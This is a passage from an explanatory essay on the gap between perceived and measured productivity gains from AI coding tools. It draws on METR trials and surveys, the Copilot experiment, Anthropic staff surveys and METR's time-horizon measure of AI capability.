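This comparison may seem unfair to AI because people in the AI group had to send the chatbot at least one message, even for tasks a sensible user might have done without it, such as adding two numbers. But in another of the studies, people could choose, and they used AI on 38 percent of the easy tasks. A separate group, asked how they would prefer to do the same tasks, chose AI for only 20 percent.

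The predictions and the timings also come from different samples, of 600 and 1,001 people, with 307 people in both. The researchers kept the samples mostly separate because someone who has already thought about a task will do it faster. The study can therefore show that the average prediction was wrong, but not that any particular person misjudged their own time. People also made their predictions before the work, so the predictions measure what they expect of AI, whereas participants in METR's exit survey estimated how much time it had saved them.

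The last of the three studies comes closer to testing what people learn from experience. Most of its 592 participants began with two tasks that they had to do either with AI or alone. Everyone then did two easy tasks and could choose whether to use AI. Those who had started with AI chose it 44.5 percent of the time, compared with 27.7 percent for those who had started alone. They also agreed less that the easy tasks were faster to do alone, by about a third of a point on a seven-point scale. So a little experience with AI made people's judgement slightly worse. But the study measured this within minutes, after only two tasks, and months of use might teach people more.

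### Where people were right, or too modest

Other experiments show that people don't always overrate AI. *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023) reports a 2022 test of GitHub Copilot, an early tool that suggests code as a programmer types. The researchers asked 95 freelance programmers to write the same simple web server in JavaScript and paid more to those who finished faster. The 35 who finished with Copilot took 71 minutes on average, and the 35 who finished without it took 161 minutes. Copilot users therefore took 55.8 percent less time, with a wide confidence interval of 21 to 89 percent.

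Afterwards, Copilot users estimated on average that it had raised their productivity by 35 percent. Peng and colleagues call this an underestimate, and it may be a bigger one than it looks. Someone who is 35 percent more productive needs 26 percent less time for the same work, but the users cut their time by 55.8 percent, which means their productivity more than doubled. If they meant productivity literally, they noticed less than half of the time they had saved.

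*Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) notes that the Copilot participants all did one standardised, self-contained task, while METR's developers worked on large projects they knew far better than any AI. The real effects were therefore likely to differ, but that doesn't explain why people's estimates were too low in one trial and too high in the other.

Outside software development, *Does AI Save Time on Product Design?* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which people made a standard series of changes to the design of a social media app. Those with an AI tool took 20 percent less time and rated the work 16 percent easier. Their impressions matched the direction of the measured effect, but they rated difficulty rather than time, so the trial can't show whether they would have estimated the time saved accurately.

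*How Do Developers Interact with AI?* (2026) describes a programming experiment with a similar result. A larger share of the 62 participants with AI than of the 14 without it completed each part of the work in 25 minutes, and the participants with AI were also more satisfied with their solutions. All ten people who solved everything correctly had used AI, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds, because so many participants had AI that chance alone would put all ten in that group about one time in nine.

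How productive people feel can also have little to do with how fast they work, even when they are doing the same task. In *Echoes of AI* (2025), an experiment in which participants extended code that other developers had written with or without AI, four participants rated their own productivity almost as high as possible. One of them had finished in 88 minutes and another in three hours. A participant who finished in 134 minutes was among the three who rated themselves lowest. The researchers picked out these few striking cases, so we can't infer from them how common such mismatches are.

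### Why the time seems shorter

Several explanations could account for the gap between felt and measured time, and none of the experiments above tests any of them directly.

The most popular explanation is that people mistake less effort for less time. *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a companion study with 1,237 participants and similar tasks, argues for this view. AI made no overall difference to how long the tasks took, but people who used it reported less effort, by 0.61 points on the seven-point scale. Time and effort were only weakly related, with a correlation of 0.26, so people can feel that they are working less without finishing sooner, as the explanation requires. To show that lower effort makes a task feel shorter, researchers would have to vary the effort while keeping the time the same, then ask people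 how long the task had taken.

People may also misjudge their own effort. In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder*, White, Rose and colleagues (2026) asked 20 computer science students to read short pieces of code with and without a chatbot. A small motor on the student's shoulder or arm buzzed every few seconds, and the student pressed a button in response. People respond more slowly when their minds are busy, so the delay shows how hard they are concentrating. With AI, the students responded 11.2 percent more slowly but did not report a heavier workload. They were still about 7 percent slower during a quiz afterwards, without the AI. In this experiment, AI added effort that the students didn't notice. The students were beginners, and half had rarely or never used a chatbot, so practice might reduce the extra load.

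A second possibility is that people forget to count the work that AI creates, such as writing prompts and waiting for answers. The Stanford figures fit this explanation well. People predicted that a task with AI would take 43 seconds in total, but participants in the trial spent 49 seconds on the prompt and another 38 seconds dealing with the answer. Waiting added little, since the model took about three seconds to reply in the companion study. On one logic puzzle, people expected AI to save them more than two minutes, but it slowed them down by almost two because they had to read long answers from GPT-4o that were hard to follow.

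Forgotten work can explain only part of the gap between the felt and measured speed of METR's developers. On a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, they thought they had needed 80 minutes with it but on average needed 119, a difference of 39 minutes. Waiting for the AI and checking its output took about 13 percent of their time, or roughly 15 of the 119 minutes. Even if they forgot all of it, more than half of the gap would remain. They may have spent some of the rest writing prompts or idle, and some may be time they remembered but didn't attribute to the AI.

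Absorption is another possible explanation. *Breaking the Spell of Vibe Coding* (Thomas, 2026) compares heavy use of coding agents to playing modern slot machines, which play cheerful sounds when someone bets 20 cents and gets 15 back, so the player feels like a winner despite losing money. Thomas suggests that an agent that produces hundreds of lines of code similarly gives its user a sense of progress, whether or not the code is any good. Denicola's game with his agent fits this description. But Thomas argues by analogy and offers no experiment, and METR's recordings fit the explanation less well, because wholly absorbed developers should not have been idle more often.

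A simpler explanation is that people report what they expected all along. METR's developers forecast a saving of 24 percent and, after weeks of using AI, estimated 20 percent. In the Copilot trial, Peng and colleagues also asked the control group, who had only watched a one-minute video about Copilot, how much it would have helped them. Their average answer was 35 percent, the same underestimate given by the developers who had used it. If experience had much influence on the estimates, the two groups should have differed.

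### Work that comes later

Measuring only the time it takes to write code can also mislead. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026), 35 people wrote one short program by themselves and another with a chatbot, and were much faster with the chatbot. The researchers then planted errors in the programs and, without warning, asked the participants to find them. On average, people found 11 percent more errors in the code they had written themselves, and finished the search 20 percent faster. Participants who relied heavily on the chatbot and engaged little with the task understood their code significantly less well.

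A participant who felt faster while writing was right, but might have lost some of the time saved as soon as something broke. Only 36 percent said they understood their own code better than the generated code. The chatbot was a fairly small open model and the programs were only one method long, so the time lost in a real project could be larger or smaller.

METR's timings include some of this later work, because developers counted the time they spent on corrections after review. Those corrections averaged 15 minutes on tasks with AI and 9 on tasks without, a difference that could be due to chance. The timings do not include maintenance months later. *Echoes of AI* examined the next stage and found no clear difference in how long developers took to extend code that others had written with or without AI. So time saved now may not always be lost later.

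### Small sample, unfamiliar tools, old models

METR's study had 16 developers, so the size of the slowdown is uncertain. METR found its participants partly through its own contacts, and developers who depend on AI may have been unwilling to give it up for half of their tasks. But even if the true effect was at the low end of the confidence interval, with tasks taking 2 percent longer, the developers' belief that AI saved them 20 percent of their time would be 22 points too high. Three quarters of the developers were slower with AI, so a few unusual people did not produce the result.

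The trial shows that the developers were wrong on average about how AI affected their speed. METR estimates that AI sped up some of them, and those developers may have judged the effect correctly.

The developers' unfamiliarity with the tools is a more serious objection to the 19 percent slowdown. Nearly all of them had used chatbots before, but only 44 percent had used Cursor. Those who had were slowed about as much as those who hadn't, and developers did not clearly improve during their first 50 hours with it. The one developer thought to have more than 50 hours of Cursor experience worked faster with AI, which suggested a long learning curve. But another developer, whom AI had slowed down, later told METR that he had used Cursor for more than 100 hours before the trial. Including him reduced the experienced users' average speed gain from about 25 percent to about zero. Denicola, who was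 new to agents, doubts that inexperience mattered much, because he found Cursor's agent easy to learn.

Inexperience might also make people worse at judging AI, in which case the gap should shrink with practice. The Stanford companion study found no sign of this, as frequent AI users expected to save about as much time as people who rarely used it. But that study concerned predictions about small tasks, and nobody has repeated METR's comparison on people who have used agents daily for a year.

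The trial's main limitation as evidence about AI today is the age of its models. The developers did most of the work in February and March 2025, before agents became dependable and running several at once became common. Denicola wrote a few months later that he would now give all nine of his AI tasks to agents working in parallel. METR (2026) considers its newer data unreliable but thinks AI was likely speeding developers up more by early 2026. The 19 percent slowdown therefore applies to experts using early-2025 tools on large projects, and is not an estimate of AI's effect on programming now.

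The finding about perception doesn't become outdated in the same way, but the direction of people's error may change. AI increased the time people took by 19 percent in METR's trial and reduced it by 56 percent in the Copilot trial, a difference of 75 points. People's estimates of the effect differed by between 6 and 15 points, depending on whether the 35 percent refers to time or to productivity. Two trials with different people, tasks and tools can't establish a rule. But if people's estimates generally vary much less than the real effect, users will overrate a weak tool and underrate a strong one, and the improvement from one to the other will seem much smaller than it is.

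A programmer who says in December 2026 that AI saves a fifth of their time may be right or may be greatly underestimating the savings. The developers in METR's experiment gave the same estimate when AI was making their work take almost a fifth longer.

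## What self-reported productivity gains measure

A programmer can check whether AI saves a fifth of their time by tossing a coin before each task, using AI only on heads, and timing every task. Developers in METR's 2025 trial worked in much the same way. A year later, many programmers refused to work this way because they no longer wanted to do half of their work without AI. People who feel that strongly about a tool probably gain a lot from it, so measuring how well users judge AI tools became harder as the tools improved.

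### Developers who refuse to work without AI

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and the same basic design, so developers again chose which tasks to submit. Ten of the 16 original developers returned, and 47 new ones joined from a wider range of projects. Together they supplied data on more than 800 tasks.

*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, February 2026) reports that the returning developers took 18 percent less time when they could use AI, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. The new developers took 4 percent less, with an interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more. Both intervals include zero, so these figures alone can't rule out that AI made no difference.

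METR thinks the real gains were probably larger, because the trial missed the people and tasks that gained most. More developers than before declined to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put some people off. Of those who took part, 30 to 50 percent said they had held back some tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided submitting any task that would take two hours with AI but twenty without it. This had also happened to some extent in the first trial. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant describes not submitting tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI.

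An invented example shows how much this selection can hide. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours by hand, and AI saves 10 percent of the time on seven of them and 80 percent on the other three. AI cuts the total from 20 hours to 13.8, a saving of 31 percent. If the developer withholds those three tasks from the trial, METR measures a saving of 10 percent. Now suppose that a year later AI saves 80 percent on six of the ten tasks. The true saving is now 52 percent, but if the developer withholds all six, METR still measures 10 percent and the trial shows no progress. METR's real data are less distorted than this, since the selection seems to have affected only a minority of developers and tasks.

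METR also had trouble with the tasks developers did submit. Some developers left tasks unfinished when they had to work without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Others worked on something else while an agent was running and could not say how many hours the first task had taken. METR calls its data "only very weak evidence" for how much the speed gain has grown since early 2025, so nobody can say how far off those developers' impressions were.

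Researchers can get around the refusals by comparing two AI models instead of comparing AI with no AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which everyone had eight hours of active working time to speed up a script that gives a model extra training. METR randomly gave each person either Claude Opus 4.6 or Fable 5, a later Anthropic model. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as people with Opus 4.6 got in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast. This design suits questions about trends because it directly measures the gain from one model to the next. But the pilot covers one task with a clear measure of success, and the gain could be much smaller or larger on other work.

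### Faster work and more valuable work

Some developers in the second trial told METR that they had started choosing tasks that suit agents. This makes "How much faster are you with AI?" harder to answer, because the answer depends on which tasks they count.

Surveys usually express the speed gain as a multiple, so a 3x speed gain means the tasks take a third as long with AI. The value gain is how much more valuable a person's whole output is with AI than without it.

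Suppose an analyst works 40 hours a week, spending 30 on core work, where AI doesn't help, and 10 using an agent to build dashboards that would have taken 90 hours by hand. Without AI, the week's output would have taken 30 + 90 = 120 hours, so the speed gain is 120 / 40 = 3 times. But the analyst would never have spent 90 hours on dashboards. If the dashboards are worth as much to the team as 15 hours of core work, the value gain is (30 + 15) / 40, or about 1.1 times. The analyst can accurately report being three times as fast, but a manager who took that to mean three times as much useful work would be wrong.

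METR (2026) makes a further distinction, between the tasks a person did before AI and the tasks the person chooses once AI is available. Let *t*ⱼ be the time one job of type *j* takes by hand and *t*′ⱼ the time it takes with AI. Let *x*ⱼ be how many such jobs the person did before AI, and *x*′ⱼ how many the person does now. Then

speed gain on old tasks = Σ *t*ⱼ*x*ⱼ / Σ *t*′ⱼ*x*ⱼ

speed gain on new tasks = Σ *t*ⱼ*x*′ⱼ / Σ *t*′ⱼ*x*′ⱼ

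Under some simplifying assumptions, the value gain lies between the speed gain on old tasks and the speed gain on new tasks. *Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) sets out the theory for someone who divides a fixed amount of time between tasks to get the most value. The reasoning is easiest to follow if doing twice as much of everything is worth twice as much. With AI, the person could do the old mix of tasks in less time and fill the remaining hours with more of it. If they choose a different mix, it must be worth at least as much, so the value gain can't be smaller than the speed gain on old tasks. Before AI, the person could have done the new mix, scaled down by the speed gain on new tasks. They chose the old mix, so it must have been worth at least as much as the scaled-down new one. The value gain therefore can't be larger than the speed gain on new tasks.

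METR's example is an engineer who writes documents and pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program's code. The engineer splits an eight-hour day equally between the two, and the value of the day's work is the square root of the product of the number of documents and the number of pull requests. A document takes an hour to write with or without AI.

| | Pull request: 1 hour by hand, ½ hour with AI | Pull request: 5 hours by hand, 1 hour with AI |
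|---|---|---|
| Speed gain on old tasks | 1.33 | 1.67 |
| Value gain | 1.41 | 2.24 |
| Speed gain on new tasks | 1.50 | 3.00 |

The three figures are close together when AI helps a little and far apart when it helps a lot. They are furthest apart for what METR calls "Cadillac tasks", such as the analyst's dashboards, which people do only because AI has made them quick. AI doesn't help with the analyst's core work at all, so the speed gain on the old tasks is 1, compared with 3 on the new ones.

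The order of the three figures also depends on people knowing which tasks AI speeds up, because they divide their time according to the gains they perceive. METR warns that mistakes about this could reverse the order. The developers in the 2025 trial thought AI was helping while it slowed them down, so they might have moved time towards the wrong tasks.

When people are asked how much faster AI makes them, they will probably think of what they did this week, which means the new tasks, so their answer will tend to be the largest of the three figures. The answer can also change in a misleading way from one year to the next. Suppose next year's agent builds the analyst's dashboards ten times as fast. The analyst could build ten times as many in the same ten hours, or build the same ones in an hour and go back to core work.

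| | Core work | Time on dashboards | Dashboards by hand | Dashboards' worth in core work | Speed gain | Value gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| This year | 30 hours | 10 hours | 90 hours | 15 hours | 3.0 | 1.13 |
| Next year, ten times as many dashboards | 30 hours | 10 hours | 900 hours | 16 hours | 23 | 1.15 |
| Next year, the same dashboards | 39 hours | 1 hour | 90 hours | 15 hours | 3.2 | 1.35 |

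The agent has improved by the same amount in the last two rows. The analyst who builds more dashboards notices an enormous improvement but gains almost nothing from it, while the one who returns to core work notices little change in speed but gains much more.

The large speed gain is some evidence of capability, because an agent that builds 900 hours' worth of dashboards in ten hours has become very good at building dashboards. The value gain better indicates how much AI has changed the analyst's job.

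### What 349 technical workers reported

Between February and April 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers, academics and company founders, how much they gained from AI in speed and in value. The median speed gain was 3 times. METR asked about value in three ways, for instance how many copies of themselves without AI their team would need to hire to replace them, and the medians ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. Speed gains were larger than value gains, as the theory predicts, though by less than METR had expected. A single task can produce a large speed gain. For example, an academic who spends a tenth of the week on a website that would take 30 times as long by hand has a speed gain of 3.9 times, even if AI speeds up nothing else.

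METR's own employees reported the lowest value gains of any group in the survey. Knowing that people in the 2025 trial had overestimated AI's effect may have made their answers more accurate, or they may have overcorrected. They may also do different kinds of work, or have less freedom to switch to tasks that suit AI. METR leans weakly towards thinking their answers were more accurate.

At the other extreme, seven people put their value gain at ten times or more on at least two of the questions. METR could look at published work by two of them and is confident that both overstated the gain. In a third case, it thought the agents were doing an impressive amount of work, but that the gain was in speed or quantity, not value.

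In METR's survey, the median respondent put the value gain at 1.3 times in March 2025 and 2 times in March 2026, and expected 2.5 times in March 2027. Respondents gave the 1.3 figure from memory, and the 2025 trial is a reason to doubt it, because developers at about that time thought AI was speeding them up when it was slowing them down. If 1.3 is too high and 2 is about right, the gain grew by more than respondents realise. If both figures are too high by the same factor, the increase of about 50% between them is still correct.

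The sample is not representative. Only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed responded, and they may have unusually strong views about AI. METR removed 10 of the original 359 responses because the answers were inconsistent or looked careless, but consistent answers can still be wrong. METR also asked what people would give up to keep their AI tools for a month, and the median answer was 29 percent of their salary. METR considers this weak evidence, partly because employers get most of the value of faster work.

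### Estimating the gain from transcripts

A separate METR study relied less on people's impressions. It used 5,305 transcripts of Claude Code sessions that seven of METR's technical staff had produced in January 2026. The researcher estimated how long people had worked by counting the ten-minute periods in which they had typed at least one message. An AI model then read a shortened version of each transcript and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the same successful results by hand.

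Dividing the second figure by the first gave speed gains of about 1.5 to 13 times, depending on the person. The researcher treats these as a soft upper limit on how much more productive AI made each person. One reason is that, in the 34 cases used to check the model, its estimates of the time by hand were mostly higher than people's own, and the two typically differed by a factor of two or three. Another is Cadillac tasks, which people would not have done without AI. Of eight pull requests that one employee reviewed, three and a half were such tasks, and they made up about 47 percent of the estimated time by hand.

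The transcripts also leave out everything people do without AI. Someone who codes with Claude Code for four hours at 4 times the usual speed and spends another four in meetings works (16 + 4) / 8 = 2.5 times as fast overall.

Several of the staff also estimated their own speed gain at the end of a working day. Every estimate was lower than the central figure calculated from that person's transcripts. The calculated figures were probably too high, and METR's employees are unusually cautious about such claims, so the gap doesn't mean that they underrated AI. Still, a method that doesn't use self-reports can produce a higher estimate than people give themselves.

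The person with the highest speed gain ran more than two agents at once on average, while the others mostly ran one. Developers in METR's trials worked on one task at a time, so the trials could miss this kind of gain. Working on several tasks at once might also make people worse at judging how long each one took, but the study did not test that.

### Perceived and measured results across studies

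Researchers have studied productivity gains most among software developers. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund, 2026) reviewed 45 papers and industry reports on how AI coding assistants affect developers. It took 167 results from the 27 that dealt explicitly with productivity and classed each as positive, negative, neutral or mixed. Of the results based on developers' perceptions, such as feeling faster, 71 percent were positive and 7 percent negative. Of the results that researchers measured, such as time or the number of errors, 55 percent were positive and 14 percent negative.

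Question wording explains some of this. A developer who disagrees with "My productivity is improved using the AI tool" may mean that AI made no difference or made things worse, so such a question can hardly produce a negative result. How researchers present their findings also matters. Of the results they tested statistically, 54 percent were positive, compared with 81 percent of those where they only described a tendency.

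Wittig and colleagues counted results by direction and ignored their size, and the perceived and measured results often came from different studies of different people. Their figures therefore can't show how much any developer overestimates AI. METR knows of only one field experiment that both measured AI's effect and asked the same people about it, its own 2025 trial.

The review also found that developers who report gains are often critical of the tools. Five of the eight results about the quality of the AI were negative, mostly because of wrong code or invented information. A user may therefore benefit from an agent and praise the time it saves, yet still complain about its mistakes and not think it very capable.

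Developers may also disagree because they work on different kinds of projects. Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues (2026) suspect in *Vibe Coding* that AI speeds up work on new code, but that the gains shrink or reverse on large, mature projects. If so, a developer who starts new projects and a developer who maintains an old one could both report their gains accurately and still give opposite answers. None of the studies that Michels and colleagues found was designed to test this.

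### Staff surveys inside AI companies

AI companies ask their own employees about productivity partly to judge whether AI is speeding up AI research. If it is, future models may arrive sooner than past progress would suggest, leaving less time to make them safe. Anthropic has published results from several such surveys.

Anthropic reports that employees in one staff study said they used Claude in 60 percent of their work and were 50 percent more productive as a result. Anthropic has also surveyed staff for its system cards, which describe each new model's abilities and risks. According to METR, the surveys for Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 each had fewer than 20 respondents, while the one for Mythos Preview, in spring 2026, had 130. The Decoder reports that the median estimate in the larger survey was a fourfold increase in output with Mythos Preview, and that Anthropic thinks the real figure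 is a bit lower.

Anthropic also found that its staff produced eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as before coding agents, but said this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that if the new code was as good and as concise as the old, the increase would still imply that each researcher got more than twice as much done. Others at METR disagree with the assumptions.

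METR has criticised how Anthropic used a survey of 16 employees to assess whether Opus 4.6 was close to automating AI research. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied mainly on the survey because the model did so well on most of the company's tests that they were no longer very informative. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it.

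METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) objects that the lowest answer employees could choose was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 percent. An employee who put the chance at 45 percent would have given the same answer as one who put it at zero. The survey's title and opening also told employees that Anthropic would use it to rule a high level of risk in or out, and one table asked about abilities that "we don't expect to see" within three months. METR thought this framing might lead people to understate the model's abilities. Based on its own trials, it also doubted that employees could make these judgments accurately.

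Five of the 16 employees did not choose "Unlikely" at first. Anthropic contacted them, and then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. Anthropic said that the five had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR had no sign that Anthropic had pressured them, but nobody asked the other eleven to reconsider, so the follow-up could only correct mistakes that made the model look more capable. One of the five had never directly answered the question, and METR objected that Anthropic had counted this missing answer as a no.

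METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but it relied on other evidence, including its own tests of the model. It advised Anthropic to survey more people, use neutral wording and let employees answer with any percentage.

Later in 2026, a small METR team spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal test results, computing power and staffing as well as employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the previous pace, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how it analysed the benchmarks. It tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the speed-up to AI assistance. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence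 METR had found most informative, so outsiders can check only part of these findings.

Employees could say they produce 4 times as much while progress is only twice as fast. Progress also depends on computing power for experiments, which doesn't grow when people write code faster, and some of the extra output will be Cadillac tasks, which people do only because AI makes them easy.

The estimate matters because Anthropic has defined a threshold in these terms. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic's policy counts acceleration as dramatic when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the reason. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed this threshold. In the system card for Mythos 5.2, its newest model in November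 2026, Anthropic decided that the model did not trigger the threshold for automated research. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) disputes this, citing METR's estimate from a few days earlier.

### Why self-reports are still worth collecting

Trials get more expensive as AI improves, because somebody has to do the tasks without it. At $50 an hour, the job that one of METR's developers avoided submitting would cost $100 with AI and $1,000 without it. A survey doesn't require anyone to work without AI, and METR could survey more than twenty times as many people as it had in its first trial.

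Surveys can also cover things that a trial with set tasks leaves out, such as whether people now attempt projects they would otherwise never have started. They can reach people whom trials miss, including developers who refuse to work without AI. And when a company hasn't released a model, its employees are among the few people who can report what using it is like. METR therefore wants AI companies to keep running surveys, but to ask about value instead of speed and to prioritize surveying managers or productivity researchers over the people doing the work.

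A survey becomes more useful when the same people answer it again. METR hopes to repeat its survey, which would let it compare the median forecast for March 2027, a gain of 2.5 times, with what respondents report then. If they report a gain of 4 times, they will have underestimated how quickly their gains were growing, even if both figures are too high.

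## From single impressions to a trend

If METR repeats its survey in March 2027, it will have answers from the same people a year apart. Most users have no such record, so they compare their rough sense of what AI can do for them now with what they remember of last year. Premise 4 requires the change they notice to match the change in capability.

### Why a level gives no slope

Suppose a programmer correctly judges that an agent finishes about half of the day-long jobs it gets. The agent might have finished a tenth of them a year ago, or it might have finished half of them for the past three years. The programmer can't tell which from today's performance alone. Estimating the trend also takes a judgement from an earlier time, and an error in either judgement affects the estimate.

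If the earlier judgement, at time *t*₁, is off by *e*₁, and the later one, at time *t*₂, is off by *e*₂, the error in the trend is

(*e*₂ − *e*₁) / (*t*₂ − *t*₁)

A person who always rates AI ten points too low still gets the trend right, because the errors cancel. Unequal errors distort the trend more when the two judgements are closer together. Suppose an agent's success rate rises by 2 points a month, and each impression of it could be up to 5 points too high or too low. A user who compares impressions two months apart could see anything from a fall of 3 points a month to a rise of 7. For impressions a year apart, the range narrows to a rise of between 1.2 and 2.8 points a month. People tend to compare models when a new one comes out, often a few months after the last, which is too short a gap to judge the trend reliably.

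### The time horizon

METR's best-known measure of the trend, the time horizon, is based on timed tasks rather than impressions. It is the task length, measured by how long skilled people take, at which an AI system succeeds half the time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. An agent then attempts each task six times. To find the time horizon, METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time a person needs.

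The horizon therefore measures how hard a task is and has little to do with how long the agent works, since agents usually finish several times faster than people. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that an agent has a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

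METR's newest figures are in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November with a task set that includes much longer tasks. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task that models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. That is about a tenfold increase per year.

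A simplified version of METR's curve shows what such growth looks like to users. If *t* is the length of a task and *h* is the horizon, the chance of success is

*p* = 1 / (1 + *t*/*h*)

METR's curve can also be steeper or flatter than this, depending on the model. The table shows a horizon doubling four times, which would take a little over a year at the current pace.

| Task length | *h* = 1 hour | 2 hours | 4 hours | 8 hours | 16 hours |
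|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 92% | 96% | 98% | 99% | 99.5% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 67% | 80% | 89% | 94% |
| 8 hours | 11% | 20% | 33% | 50% | 67% |

A person who gives AI only five-minute jobs sees little improvement, because it nearly always completed them from the start, while someone who gives it day-long jobs sees it go from being of little practical use to finishing two in three.

The horizon is uncertain, especially for the best models. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's older task set had too few long tasks to narrow that interval, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Analysis choices also matter more as models approach the top of the range. When METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake in March, recent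 models' horizons fell by up to 20 percent, while earlier models' changed less.

The growth rate seems more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take. A systematic error in the human times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short, but the doubling time never moved by more than 10 percent, because equal errors again cancel. The reanalysis could not test whether METR had hired stronger people for the harder tasks, which would distort the doubling time too. The doubling time also depends on the choice of tasks. When METR (2026) moved to a larger task set in January, it fell from 109 days to 89 for the same recent models.

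### Ceilings

Users who give AI only five-minute jobs see little improvement, because a tool that already succeeds 92 percent of the time can gain at most 8 percentage points. Their failures have fallen from one job in 13 to about one in 190. A person who kept a tally would see this clearly, but hardly anyone keeps one, and problems that no longer happen are easy to miss.

The same improvement can be decisive for somebody else. Suppose a company chains together 100 five-minute steps, and a single failure spoils the result. If the failures are independent, the whole chain works about 0.03 percent of the time at the first horizon and 59 percent at the last.

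Users can also create an apparent plateau by giving better tools harder work. When the horizon is one hour, a programmer who assigns ten-minute jobs sees 86 percent of them succeed. If the horizon grows to 16 hours and the programmer assigns jobs of 2 hours and 40 minutes, the success rate is still 86 percent, although the jobs are sixteen times as long.

### Thresholds

At the other end, a tool can improve for years without being of any use. Let *T* be the time a job takes by hand and *c* the time it takes to instruct an agent and check its work. If the agent fails, the user does the job by hand after all, so the expected time with the agent is

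*c* + (1 − *p*) × *T*

The agent saves time only if its success rate *p* is greater than *c*/*T*, where *c* is the time a person spends on instructions and checking and *T* is the time the job would take them without the agent. If a three-hour job needs an hour and a half of instructions and checking, the agent has to succeed more than half the time.

| Horizon | Chance of success | Expected time with the agent | Time saved by a sensible user |
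|---|---|---|---|
| 1¼ hours | 29% | 3 hours 37 minutes | None (does it by hand) |
| 2½ hours | 45% | 3 hours 8 minutes | None (does it by hand) |
| 5 hours | 63% | 2 hours 38 minutes | 22 minutes |
| 10 hours | 77% | 2 hours 12 minutes | 48 minutes |

The horizon doubles at every step, but the user gains nothing from the first doubling and then suddenly starts to gain. A second jump can come when the user trusts the agent enough to skim its work instead of reading every line, which saves far more time at the same success rate.

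This fits what happened to developers around December 2025. GPT-5, available to them that August, had a horizon of a little under two and a half hours, and Cotra puts Claude Opus 4.5, released in November, at about five. On the simplified curve, that increase would have moved a developer with three-hour jobs like the one above from the second row of the table to the third. Willison thought the new models were incremental improvements that happened to cross a threshold, and the table shows how that is possible.

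People with different jobs also start to find AI tools good enough at different times. In October 2025, Karpathy expected the problems with agents to take about a decade to work through, and complained, among other things, that nobody could tell a model something and rely on it to remember. Willison agreed that agents able to replace a human employee weren't coming that year, but replied that coding agents that were very good at running tools in a loop were "here already". They barely disagreed about what the agents could do, but Karpathy was comparing them to an employee or an intern, while Willison was comparing them to a tool.

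Crossing a threshold may not fully explain the change that winter, because progress itself also seems to have sped up. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) dates the faster progress that METR found at Anthropic to October 2025. Developers who felt that something had changed were probably right about that too, but they couldn't have known from their own experience how much of the change came from faster progress and how much from crossing the threshold.

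### Getting used to new abilities, and getting better at using them

People who judge progress by how surprised they are tend to think it is slowing down, because they get used to abilities that once amazed them. Patel describes how expectations have shifted in mathematics. In 2023 people complained that a model couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2024 that it could barely solve any high school competition problems. After the Olympiad gold medal in 2025, models solved open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and people wondered whether they had succeeded only because nobody else had tried. Then an AI system solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. At each stage, people treated the previous achievement as the baseline. Patel's evidence is anecdotal, and measuring how quickly people's standards change would require repeated surveys of the same people.

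Users also change in a way that has the opposite effect. They learn what to hand over, how to describe it and where to look for mistakes, so their results improve even when the model stays the same. In *Why Dwarkesh Is Wrong About AGI*, Miessler replied to Patel's 2025 essay that Patel had a "Skill Issue", and that a hundred hours of tinkering were too few to find the real limits of the tools. If Miessler was right, some of the progress Patel would have seen with another few hundred hours would have come from his own growing skill.

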